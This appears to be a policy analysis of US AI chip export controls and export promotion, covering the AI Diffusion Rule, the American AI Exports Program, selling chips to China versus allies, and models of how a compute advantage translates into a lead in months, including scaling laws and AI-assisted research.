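Graylin and Rosenwasser worry most about customers who were never the target of a restriction. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (2026), they write about the June 2026 order that barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that every foreign government and business learned from this that depending on American AI is a risk.

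Rival suppliers saw an opportunity. The Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model the next day and promoted it as free of borders. The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised frontier capability "without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser say none of this was a coincidence. But Z.ai cannot have trained its model in a day. The order can explain the advertising and perhaps the release date, though not the model's existence. Some customers would have chosen open-weight models anyway because they are cheap.

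Customers who fear losing access will turn away from American companies only if an alternative is good enough and seems safer. A company choosing a model for routine office work is more likely to find such an alternative than one that needs the strongest model. Supporters of restriction can also argue that the June order was blunt, and that a stable rule aimed at China would give Brazilian or Japanese customers little to fear. But those customers would have to trust Washington to keep the rule stable, and Washington changed its chip policy several times in 2025 alone.

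The America First Policy Institute faces the same difficulty. It criticises the AI Diffusion Rule for alienating allies such as Portugal, and says partners must see the American stack as reliable. Yet it also wants exported chips to report their location to the Commerce Department, and suggests that Congress could require large foreign data centres to let the department verify what kind of work they do. These checks would make it harder for China to use the chips, but a government already worried about depending on Washington might prefer a supplier that did not require them.

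### Using AI matters more than inventing it

Graylin and Rosenwasser compare AI to electricity, which was useful in almost every industry. They expect national success to depend on how widely and safely AI spreads through industry, regardless of which laboratory reaches a given capability first. Huang similarly told Patel that applications are the most important layer of the AI industry, because whoever uses AI most will benefit most. The Internet Governance Project, which cites Jeffrey Ding's historical work, doubts that a lead of six or nine months would decide a conflict between the United States and China.

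The case for broad adoption is more plausible if countries without the best model can soon get one that is nearly as good, and if the leader cannot do anything decisive in the meantime. McGuire replies that a few months can matter a great deal when a new model finds flaws in the software that runs banks and hospitals. A chip shortage should slow China's use of AI as well as its research.

This claim also supports exports less than it first appears to, because an American factory can benefit from AI whether or not a factory in India uses it too. If national power comes from using AI, selling chips to China could even be a mistake, because the chips would let its companies use more AI. Graylin and Rosenwasser expect China to account for about 45 per cent of global manufacturing by 2030, which would give it many places to use AI.

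Huang can avoid this conclusion only by repeating his claim that China already has enough chips. Graylin and Rosenwasser have less need to avoid it, because they doubt that any one country can keep the gains from AI to itself and want the United States to cooperate with others where the stakes are shared.

### Selling to China and selling to everyone else

The America First Policy Institute agrees with Sacks that the country with the largest ecosystem will win, but draws the opposite conclusion about China. It wants the government to reserve about $75 billion of its lending and investment capacity for exports of American AI. It also wants to ban sales to China of the immersion lithography machines that Chinese factories have used to make their most advanced chips, and suggests that Congress could stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips abroad.

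The institute says China makes so few AI chips that any it exports leave fewer for use at home. Keeping production low would therefore protect American companies from Chinese competition in other countries. Sacks wants to limit the same competition by reducing Huawei's revenue. The institute's plan should do more to slow Huawei if it has customers waiting but too few chipmaking machines, while Sacks's plan makes more sense if Huawei has the machines but needs customers to pay for expansion. A government could do both by selling China chips while withholding the machines to make them.

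The case for selling chips to countries other than China is easier to make. Beijing cannot order an Indian or Brazilian company to buy from Huawei, so American suppliers have a better chance of keeping those customers. The added compute also goes to a country that Washington is not trying to hold back, provided Chinese companies do not smuggle or rent the chips. The revenue argument does not favour either China or other countries, since a scarce chip sold to India can delay an American order just as one sold to China can. China differs in its size, its many developers and the chance to take sales from Huawei, which is why the case for selling there relies so heavily on lock-in and on weakening Huawei.

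In mid-2025, Sacks said that "restricting China makes sense" but that the United States had to win everywhere else, according to Fox Business' *Trump's top tech expert warns US can't get complacent in AI competition*. That July, he opposed selling China the best chips but supported sales of the H20, which he called "deprecated", as Lowe (2025) reported in *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*. By December, he was defending sales of the more powerful H200, arguing that it too was now a "lagging" chip.

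A chip counts as lagging once Nvidia releases a better one, and Huang promises a new product every year. If officials kept to this test, China could buy better and better chips, eventually including the blocked Blackwell chips. Sacks accepted in the Hewitt interview that people would always disagree about where to draw the line.

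## The case for denying rivals while supplying allies

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department named the first 33 groups of companies it would help sell American AI abroad. The same day it released its rule on rented chips, which also requires licences for chip sales to five more countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Several Washington think tanks had argued since early 2025 for pairing these policies, keeping the newest chips from China and selling the whole AI stack to almost everyone else. Anthropic recommends a similar mix, but the think tanks say more about how one policy could help the other.

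### How controls could help exports

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Closing Window to Win* (2025) argues that the United States should win customers while controls are holding China back. The paper accepts that Chinese firms may eventually build their own chip supply chain. They could then sell data centres around the world and use the revenue and data to overtake American companies. To win customers before that happens, the paper proposes using finance, technical standards and export rules, a strategy it calls "full-stack diffusion".

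*Promote and Protect America's AI Advantage* (2025), by Janet Egan, Paul Scharre and Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), used "promote" differently, mostly to mean building at home. The paper, published on the day President Trump took office, called for faster permits for data centres and power plants. It expected that within five years training a leading model would take about five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. "Protect" meant guarding model weights against theft and demanding similar security from foreign data centres that receive American chips.

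CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (July 2025) proposes that the United States and its closest allies keep frontier training to themselves and supply other partners with "subfrontier" compute. The United States would also help these partners get useful AI applications, so that they feel less need for their own frontier data centres.

Controls may also help American exports more directly. Alibaba and Huawei market "AI in a box", a package of Huawei chips, Alibaba's cloud services and trained models, but China has few chips to spare for foreign buyers. CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025) warns that large sales of Nvidia's H200 to China would make it easier for China to export its own advanced chips. Sacks's opposite view again holds only if Huawei is short of customers rather than factory capacity.

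### The Framework for AI Diffusion

In its last days in office, the Biden administration tried to write both policies into one regulation, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It paired new controls on chips and closed model weights with licence exceptions meant to make exports easier, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's official summary. It also sorted the world into three tiers, which Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies describes in *The AI Diffusion Framework*.

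| Tier | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 close partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | No limit |
| 2 | Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates | The equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100s per country through 2027, with more for approved companies |
| 3 | Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran | Presumption of denial |

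The cap limited the total performance of a country's imported chips, so newer chips used it up faster. A country could import 50,000 H100s or about 13,000 of the later GB300. CSIS put the price of the H100s at roughly $1.25 billion and calculated that they held more than double the compute behind GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. The allowance was deliberately fixed through 2027, while the leading developers' needs kept growing, to keep the middle tier at least one generation behind the frontier. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100 equivalents, needed only a notification and did not count towards the cap.

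A company from a middle-tier country could apply for a higher limit, rising to about 320,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2027. To qualify, it had to meet strict security standards, cut supply-chain ties with China and get approval from four federal departments. American cloud companies had an easier route, since one approval let them build almost anywhere as long as they kept at least half of their AI compute in the United States, at least three-quarters in the top tier and no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country.

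This difference would have helped American companies win business. Suppose a Malaysian firm borrows heavily to build a data centre and then waits for permission to fill it with chips. Its loan payments come due whether or not it has customers, so it will probably lease the building to an American company that already has approval. Once local customers have moved their data there and trained their staff on American software, switching to another provider becomes expensive.

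The framework also required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about ten times the level CSIS gives for GPT-4. Otherwise a company could have trained a model in a permitted data centre and sent its weights to China. Approved companies could send weights to top-tier countries without a licence, and open-weight models were exempt.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it. The administration also told officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. By March 2026 the Commerce Department reportedly had a global licensing plan that would have weighed agreements between governments and the compute each buyer wanted, but it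 withdrew that too, according to the America First Policy Institute. The caps therefore never stopped a shipment, so the argument about how the middle tier would have reacted rests on predictions.

### The dispute over the middle tier

Poland and the Baltic states, which strongly support American security policy, were in the same tier as Yemen. CSIS expected resentment, but its main worry was how richer middle-tier countries would respond. Besides the two responses most people assumed, seeking promotion to the top tier or drifting towards China, Harithas saw a "Third Way", in which these countries would pool their money and build AI systems that were good enough for most purposes and free of American control. They could design chips for narrow industrial jobs, for example, or use RISC-V, a chip architecture that anyone may use without a licence. Chips worse than Nvidia's would be good enough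 if using them was less trouble than meeting Washington's conditions.

He also thought the exemption for open-weight models would backfire. It would give middle-tier developers another reason to build on open models, and China was the most prolific supplier of those.

Defenders of the framework usually reply that it would have affected only a few countries. More than half of the world's AI data-centre capacity was already in the United States, and over three-quarters was in the top tier. Few middle-tier countries did leading AI research. CSIS answers that telling a country it is unlikely to succeed is very different from forbidding it to try. It also points to Malaysia, where analysts expected data-centre capacity to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 by 2027.

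Malaysia is an awkward example for the critics because ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, expected to lease 628 megawatts there. A good part of the threatened capacity would therefore have served the rival that the framework was meant to hold back. India is a better example for them because it planned almost as much capacity as Malaysia and had closer ties to American cloud companies, so a cap there would have hurt a friendly country a lot with rather little effect on China.

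Governments have become more interested in having their own AI since then. In *What I Heard in Delhi About Sovereign AI*, Chavez (2026) counts roughly 130 government-backed projects outside the United States and China, up from about 50 in 2024. This looks like the drift Harithas predicted, but most of that period came after Washington had dropped the caps. The announcement of the caps alone may have frightened some governments into starting projects, while others may have started them because AI had become more useful or because of American tariffs.

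Harithas concedes that alienating the middle tier could be acceptable if human-level AI were only two or three years away. A group of countries would struggle to build a rival chip industry in that time. The framework therefore makes more sense on Amodei's short timetable than on Ding's, which runs to decades.

### The American AI Exports Program

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. It offers help to American sellers instead of limiting what countries can buy. The International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals for American AI Exports* (2026) invited companies to form consortia and submit packages between April and June 2026. Each package had to cover hardware, data systems, models, security and applications, but foreign buyers could choose individual layers.

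American diplomats present a designated consortium's package to foreign governments. The consortium also gets faster export licensing and priority access to federal finance, according to the Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia*. A later track, which opened for applications on 30 November 2026, lets companies seek the same kind of support for a single deal without offering the full stack.

The department received 78 applications, the International Trade Administration (2026) announced in July. Officials had expected a third as many and warned that they had too few staff for the expanding work, according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026), a report by the news agency IANS. The department had planned to decide within 60 days of each submission. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that the department named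 the first 33 consortia four and a half months after the deadline and renamed the scheme "American SI Exports". Salesforce's package runs AI agents on the company's own models and those of other developers.

Designation only allows a consortium to ask for federal help, however, and the consortium still has to find a buyer. The first project officials marketed under the programme was a data centre in South Korea, a close ally that already bought from American suppliers. Just Security's *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026) cites it to illustrate the risk that the government will take credit for deals that companies would have made anyway. The call for proposals named no priority countries and explained its four selection factors in fewer than 70 words. The article recommends requiring each company to identify the obstacle blocking its deal and show how federal help would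 remove it.

Even in a well-run programme, the deals that need government support would be the ones most likely to be bad business. The countries where Chinese suppliers compete seriously are also the ones that most want to avoid choosing between Washington and Beijing.

The programme also has little money of its own. The Export-Import Bank had about $100 billion available to lend in September 2025, but its chair planned to use it for minerals, nuclear energy and natural gas, according to the America First Policy Institute. The largest export deal of the period came from direct talks between governments. CNAS reports that in May 2025 the United States agreed to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The framework's basic cap would have allowed the country about 50,000 over three years.

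### Where selling and denying collide

Foreign buyers of American chips may pass them on or rent them out. In 2025 a Chinese company bought access to 2,304 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and ByteDance has used a Malaysian data centre with 36,000 of them. Both arrangements were legal, according to the America First Policy Institute. The framework limited how many chips reached the middle tier, to leave fewer for China. An export drive increases the number, so it depends much more on checking who uses them. Before the November rule those checks were uneven. Gulf buyers went through rigorous licence reviews while most shipments to Malaysia needed no licence, although the institute considers Malaysia the greater risk.

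When chips are scarce, selling them to China can leave fewer for American companies. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, said in late 2025 that demand was about three times what it could produce. New factories take two to four years to build. Sanders, Egan and Madigan conclude in CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) that even older chips such as the H200 use this capacity. In March 2026, when uncertainty over the rules stalled H200 sales to China, Nvidia moved TSMC capacity to its next generation of chips, which OpenAI and Google had ordered.

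Chip scarcity seems to count against selling to allies too. The CNAS researchers reply that most exported chips go into data centres that American companies build abroad and use for their own customers and research. If Washington stopped those exports, the companies might have chips but nowhere to install them. This reply works well for an American company's data centre in Australia, but less well when an Indonesian company buys chips for its own use. The case for that sale has to rest on the buyer's later loyalty or on keeping a Chinese supplier out.

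Sellers also have to promise reliable supply while Washington keeps the power to interrupt it. The administration offers partners "sovereign AI" built on American technology. CNAS's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) explains that partners would decide how to configure their systems, but the chips, frontier models and cloud services would remain under American control. Many governments want sovereignty because they fear that Washington will change the rules or use their dependence against them. IFP, a Washington think tank, warns that Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria may see even an offer of long-term partnership as coercive. The order that cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models in June 2026 made the promise even harder to believe, and Brookings wrote that the administration had "set fire to its own strategy".

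Buyers may accept conditions that they know about from the start. If a buyer must screen its customers, for example, it can work out the cost before deciding whether to buy. It cannot do that for a condition that Washington might add after the data centre is built, and faster licensing for the seller does not reduce that risk.

In December 2025, CNAS proposed that exporters use interoperable standards so that customers can change vendors. This would reassure buyers, but in the same paper CNAS also hopes that American infrastructure will "lock in an enduring advantage" over China. The two aims are compatible if customers switch only among American and allied suppliers, but standards that make it easy to replace one American vendor with another could also make it easier to switch to a Chinese one.

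### Control at several layers

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) agrees that the United States should work with allies to limit its adversaries' access, but argues that Washington relies too heavily on chip controls. Developers can also improve models with better algorithms, and smugglers keep finding ways around the controls. The paper suggests that governments also set compute thresholds for training powerful models, restrict who may query a model and at what scale, and verify cloud providers' customers. A rival would find it much harder to evade all of these limits than just one.

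The Framework for AI Diffusion also covered chips, data centres and weights. Chatham House's proposal differs in having allies write and enforce the rules together, because evasion tends to happen in the gaps between national systems. Limits on queries would still not restrict open-weight models.

Chatham House also advises American allies to spread their digital infrastructure among like-minded countries, so that no single government controls every layer. An ally that followed this advice might buy American chips but use a European cloud and its own model. It would help deny China compute while declining most of what the Exports Program offers.

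## What an advantage in computing power implies by itself

Every plan to withhold chips assumes that the country with more compute will build better models. How much better depends on how fast both sides are growing and how much the follower can copy. Anthropic cites a study estimating that, with tighter restrictions, America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. On plausible assumptions, that advantage would give a lead of only roughly a year, and the lead would not grow by itself.

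### How error falls as compute rises

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and developers call its average error the loss. Some of the loss is irreducible, because nobody could predict the text perfectly. The rest falls as a power of compute, a regularity known as a scaling law. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind gave the best-known version in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

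L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, E its irreducible part, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training text. The team fitted the constants A, B, α and β to experiments. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute must choose between a larger model and more text. Two years earlier, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most extra compute into model size. Hoffmann's team found that model size and training text should grow at the same pace.

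If a developer follows this advice, the reducible loss falls in proportion to compute raised to a small negative exponent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts the exponent's size at 0.154 for Hoffmann's experiments and 0.093 for its own, which used other data and much smaller models. At 0.154, cutting the reducible loss by a tenth takes twice the compute, and halving it takes 90 times as much. At 0.093, the same cuts take three times and about 1,700 times the compute. An elevenfold compute advantage in a single training run therefore lowers the reducible loss by 20 to 31 per cent.

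Loss is a poor guide to what a model can do for its users. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, is a better one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how the index rises with training compute. Their estimate implies that an elevenfold increase in compute raises the index by about 16 points. The gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, is also about 16 points.

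Developers now also spend a great deal of compute on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that the share of problems solved follows an S-shaped curve instead of a power law:

P = P0 + (Pmax − P0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^s)

P0 is the starting pass rate, Pmax the ceiling, Cmid the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and s the steepness of the curve. If s is 1, a developer at Cmid who gets 11 times as much compute goes from 50 to 92 per cent of the possible gain. A developer at ten times Cmid goes only from 91 to 99 per cent with the same increase. The same advantage in compute can therefore raise the pass rate a lot or very little, depending on how close both sides are to the ceiling.

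Most developers seem to be far from the plateau. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that a straight line in the logarithm of compute fitted the data about as well as the S-curve, because the plateau usually appears well beyond the compute that developers can afford. Both curves made reliable predictions for mathematics up to twice the compute used to fit them, and noisier ones for coding and planning. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size and training settings follow power laws in compute, so developers can use small runs to help plan large ones. Neither study shows how much an elevenfold advantage in compute would improve performance.

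Models can also use more compute while they answer, by reasoning for longer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in the compute used for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from text. But longer reasoning makes each answer more expensive, so a follower with few chips might match the leader's score on a test and still be unable to offer such reasoning to millions of customers.

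### Effective compute and the time lag

Better algorithms and data let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho explains that researchers multiply training compute by this gain in efficiency to get "effective compute". A developer that doubles both its compute and its training efficiency has four times as much effective compute.

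This makes it possible to turn an advantage in compute into time. Suppose the leader has R times as much effective compute as the follower, and both multiply theirs by g every year. The leader was at the follower's present level when it had R times less than it has now. The time since then is the number of years it takes to grow R-fold:

lag in years = log R / log g

Suppose, for example, that g = 10. If R is 11, the lag is 1.04 years, or about 12.5 months. The smallest gap between American and Chinese models that Epoch AI has measured since 2023 is four months, which would correspond to a ratio of only about 2.2. The average gap is seven months, which would correspond to a ratio of about 3.8.

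If America keeps 11 times China's effective compute until 2030, the formula gives it a constant lead of 12.5 months, even though both sides will have far better models by then. The lead grows only if China's effective compute grows more slowly than America's. If America's grows tenfold a year and China's eightfold, the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago America had China's current effective compute, widens by about 1.2 months a year. The forward-looking gap, which is how long China will take to reach America's current level, starts at 13.8 months and widens by about 1.3 months a year.

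Export controls could produce such a difference by freezing the quality of the chips a country may buy. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the performance of Nvidia's best chips in a common format for AI calculations doubles every 1.43 years, which is about 1.6-fold growth a year. If both sides bought equal numbers of chips, a buyer restricted to one fixed chip would fall behind by a further factor of 1.6 each year. At g = 10, that would add about two and a half months to the lag each year. In practice, the US government has revised its limits. According to the same study, the latest revision narrowed the gap between the best controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold.

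### The lag at current rates of growth

Researchers agree that effective compute is growing very fast, but they disagree on the rate. For compute alone, Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the world's stock of AI chips is growing 3.3-fold a year and the compute used to train notable models four- to fivefold. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 finding that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year.

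Efficiency is harder to measure because developers rarely disclose how much compute they used. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that pretraining efficiency triples each year. By February 2026, Ho's best guess for all of training was a tenfold gain per year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 50. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach) puts the annual gain at only about 1.6-fold when data and model size stay fixed.

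| Compute growth a year | Efficiency growth a year | g | Lag if R = 11 | R for a 4-month lag | R for a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 3 | 7.8 | 14.0 months | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 3.3 | 3 | 9.9 | 12.6 months | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| 2.6 | 10 | 26 | 8.8 months | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 4.5 | 10 | 45 | 7.6 months | 3.6 | 9.2 |

An elevenfold advantage gives a lead of 14 months at the slowest of these rates and less than eight at the fastest. The leader is equally far ahead in effective compute in all four cases, so each month of a shorter lead contains more progress. But some uses of a lead take a set amount of calendar time. Banks and hospitals that need a year to repair their software will still need a year if AI improves faster, so as g rises, the lead is less likely to give them the time McGuire's argument requires.

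By the same arithmetic, Anthropic's target of a 12- to 24-month lead requires a ratio of g for 12 months and g squared for 24. At the slowest rate in the table, the United States would need 8 to 61 times China's effective compute, and at the fastest, 45 to about 2,000 times. Unless American companies also had better algorithms that China could not copy, an elevenfold advantage in chips would give them a 12-month lead only if effective compute grew no faster than elevenfold a year.

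Growth in training compute may slow soon. Epoch AI found that frontier training runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and expects them to reach a practical limit of nine months around 2027. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If runs stop lengthening and developers do not compensate by buying chips faster, g will fall and a given compute ratio will correspond to a lead of more months.

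### National totals and single models

The elevenfold figure compares countries, but individual companies train models. Suppose five American developers share their country's compute equally, while China gives all of its compute to one developer. Each American developer then has 2.2 times as much compute as the Chinese one, which at g = 10 puts the Chinese developer four months behind. China has not concentrated its compute like this. In 2025, Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Still, a government that could direct its companies to pool their chips could shorten the lag without making or buying more.

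The size of individual data centres also matters, because it is easiest to train a model on chips in one place. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Developers also put only a small part of their research compute into the final run that produces a model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share at 9.6 per cent for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12.3 per cent for Z.ai and 22.6 per cent for MiniMax over slightly later periods. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. OpenAI spent about 35 times as much as MiniMax on research compute, but only about 15 times as much on final runs. At g = 10, using the smaller ratio shortens the lag by more than four months. These ratios compare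 dollars, however, and experiments usually use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

Compute also limits how many people can use a model once it exists. With 11 times the compute, a country can serve about 11 times as many users of a similar model, or set 11 times as many copies to work on its own problems. This advantage does not run out after a year, because when the follower matches the leader's old model, it can still run only a fraction as many copies of it. The ratio for serving users can differ from the ratio for training, since some chips, like the H20, are better suited to serving. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year in which computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

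### Why followers reach old capabilities cheaply

The formula assumes that both sides benefit equally from better algorithms. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains the consequences. The cost of training a program to classify images in a standard test with 93 per cent accuracy fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 by 2021. Falling costs let more developers reach a given level of performance, which the paper calls the access effect. They also let a developer with a fixed budget reach a higher level, the performance effect. The same improvements therefore help small companies reach last year's capabilities and large companies reach new ones.

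Even a follower whose stock of chips never grew would therefore catch up with today's frontier, though the leader would have advanced by then. With one-eleventh of the leader's compute, the follower would need 26 months if efficiency tripled every year and 12.5 months if it grew tenfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a still higher rate for reaching capabilities that already exist, and at that rate the follower would need seven months.

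The leader's advantage shrinks when performance on a task has a ceiling. Computers have recognised handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so nobody gains much from a better digit reader. Pilz and colleagues expect followers to catch up on tasks like this, but they think even a small advantage can be worth a great deal in direct contests such as stock trading. Like McGuire, they think a leader can use its head start to repair software, but they doubt this would always work in biology, because even a stronger model might fail to find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one helped design.

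Followers can also copy, and repeating an experiment takes far fewer resources when you know that it works. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several companies followed within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its own reasoning model, R1, with about a tenth of the compute used for o1, although the figure for o1 is a rough guess.

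Copying has limits, though. Even a company that learned a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train its own model. Leaders can also learn from followers, particularly when Chinese companies publish their weights. If followers could skip most experiments, they should spend a larger share of their research compute on final training runs than leaders do. MiniMax does, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu conclude that three companies are too few to settle the question.

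Distillation favours the follower more clearly. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen. The model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent on a mathematics competition, against 79.8 per cent for R1, but the one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9 per cent. Ho tentatively guesses that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs several-fold across a broad range of skills, but not tenfold, and that followers still need large-scale reinforcement learning of their own.

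A several-fold saving in compute can shorten the lag a great deal. If a follower with one-eleventh of the leader's compute uses it three times as efficiently, the effective ratio falls to 3.7, and the lag at g = 10 is just under seven months. That matches the measured average, but a ninefold disadvantage at g = 45 gives about the same lag without any distillation. We therefore cannot tell from a seven-month gap alone whether China has more chips than people think, copies well, or benefits from very fast progress in efficiency.

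### Efficiency gains that appear only at scale

Some algorithms help large developers more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models using transformers, which nearly all developers now use, and LSTMs, which preceded them. The transformers needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTMs to reach a high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower loss, which took more compute. Most of the other improvements the team tested gave the same modest saving at every size, and together they reduced compute by less than a factor of ten.

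Gundlach's team then extrapolated to the compute used by leading models in 2023 and estimated that efficiency had improved 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. The switch to transformers and Hoffmann's advice on balancing model size against the amount of training text accounted for 88 per cent of this on a logarithmic scale. A developer with a very small budget would have gained only about 20-fold over the same period. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the 2023 figure rests on a long extrapolation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had found such effects of scale negligible, but it relied on published results from many developers, while Gundlach's team ran controlled comparisons.

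The finding matters for catching up because a scale-dependent innovation can give a larger gain in capability to developers with larger budgets, whereas a scale-independent one gives everyone the same gain at a fixed budget (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*). Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds that researchers can mistake the growing advantage of one old invention for a stream of new ones. For example, if a developer keeps scaling up transformers, the transformers' efficiency relative to an LSTM rises every year, even if nobody invents anything.

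This kind of growth does not help a follower catch up. China's developers already use transformers and need more compute to get more out of them. If all measured progress were of this kind, the lag formula should use only the growth of compute. Compute grows 3.3-fold a year, so an elevenfold disadvantage would then mean a lag of 24 months instead of 12.6. The actual lag is probably in between, because better data and training methods do help even when compute is fixed. Still, the simple formula probably understates how much an advantage in chips helps a leader whose methods nobody can copy.

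### Data, talent and electricity

Chips are of little use to a developer who lacks other inputs, such as good data. Ho thinks much of the recent progress in efficiency may have come from better data, including text written by other models and the practice problems used in reinforcement learning. American developers spend billions of dollars on data, and a Chinese company can get some of the same benefit by distilling the American models.

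American companies also pay better. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for lower prices in China. But a shortage of compute does not rule out original work. DeepSeek's researchers invented two widely admired methods, one that reduces the memory a model needs and one that reduces the compute needed for reinforcement learning.

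China has an advantage in electricity. In the United States, local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If a leading country can buy chips but can't power them, its compute will grow more slowly, and a follower with spare electricity could narrow the ratio between their compute if it could get the chips.

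### From compute to better algorithms

Anthropic's claim that a lead in compute compounds depends first on experiments, and this part is convincing. All three companies that Denain and Wu examined spent more than three-quarters of their research compute on something other than final runs. They would be unlikely to do this if experiments taught them little. Small experiments also can't easily replace large ones, because many ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one, and an improvement that depends on scale may look unimpressive until it is tested with a lot of compute.

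The effect of a given amount of extra compute is harder to estimate. Google and OpenAI had plenty of compute when they developed transformers and reasoning models, but they also had many of the best researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to measure how far researchers can substitute for experimental compute, but it was inconclusive.

How long the advantage lasts depends on secrecy. If better algorithms spread at once, both sides gain and the lag stays at log R / log g. If nothing spreads and each side's discoveries depend only on its own compute, the follower makes each discovery when its compute reaches the level at which the leader made it. The lag is then log R divided by the logarithm of compute growth alone, or 24 months in the example with 3.3-fold growth. Secrecy roughly doubles the lead in this case but does not make it grow from year to year.

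So an advantage in compute "compounds" in a limited sense. More compute gives the leader better algorithms as well as larger training runs, and together these put it further ahead than either would alone. But the gap in months keeps widening only if the leader also keeps increasing its share of compute, or if its research accelerates in a way that the follower's does not.

### When AI does the research

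AI systems that improve AI could provide that acceleration, and they already do some of the work. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In a study listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, people who contribute to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, added code representing a very large amount of effort on about 8 per cent of working days, up from about 2 per cent a year earlier.

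Cunningham and colleagues ask when such help would make progress speed up by itself, with no further growth in chips or staff. They multiply three quantities:

return to research × extra research effort per index point × index points gained from efficiency > 1

The return to research is how fast efficiency grows for a given growth in research effort. The paper sets it at 1, on the assumption that efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The last quantity, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, is about 6.5. The product exceeds 1 if a model that scores one point higher makes research at least 15 per cent more productive.

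The paper estimates the actual effect by taking the fourfold gain in productivity that Anthropic's engineers reported in April 2026 and spreading it over the 16 points that separate recent models from those of early 2025. This gives a gain of 9 per cent per point, though the paper says the engineers' figure is probably too high. At 9 per cent, each gain in efficiency leads to a further gain about 0.6 times as large, so a single improvement would grow to about 2.4 times its original size and then stop.

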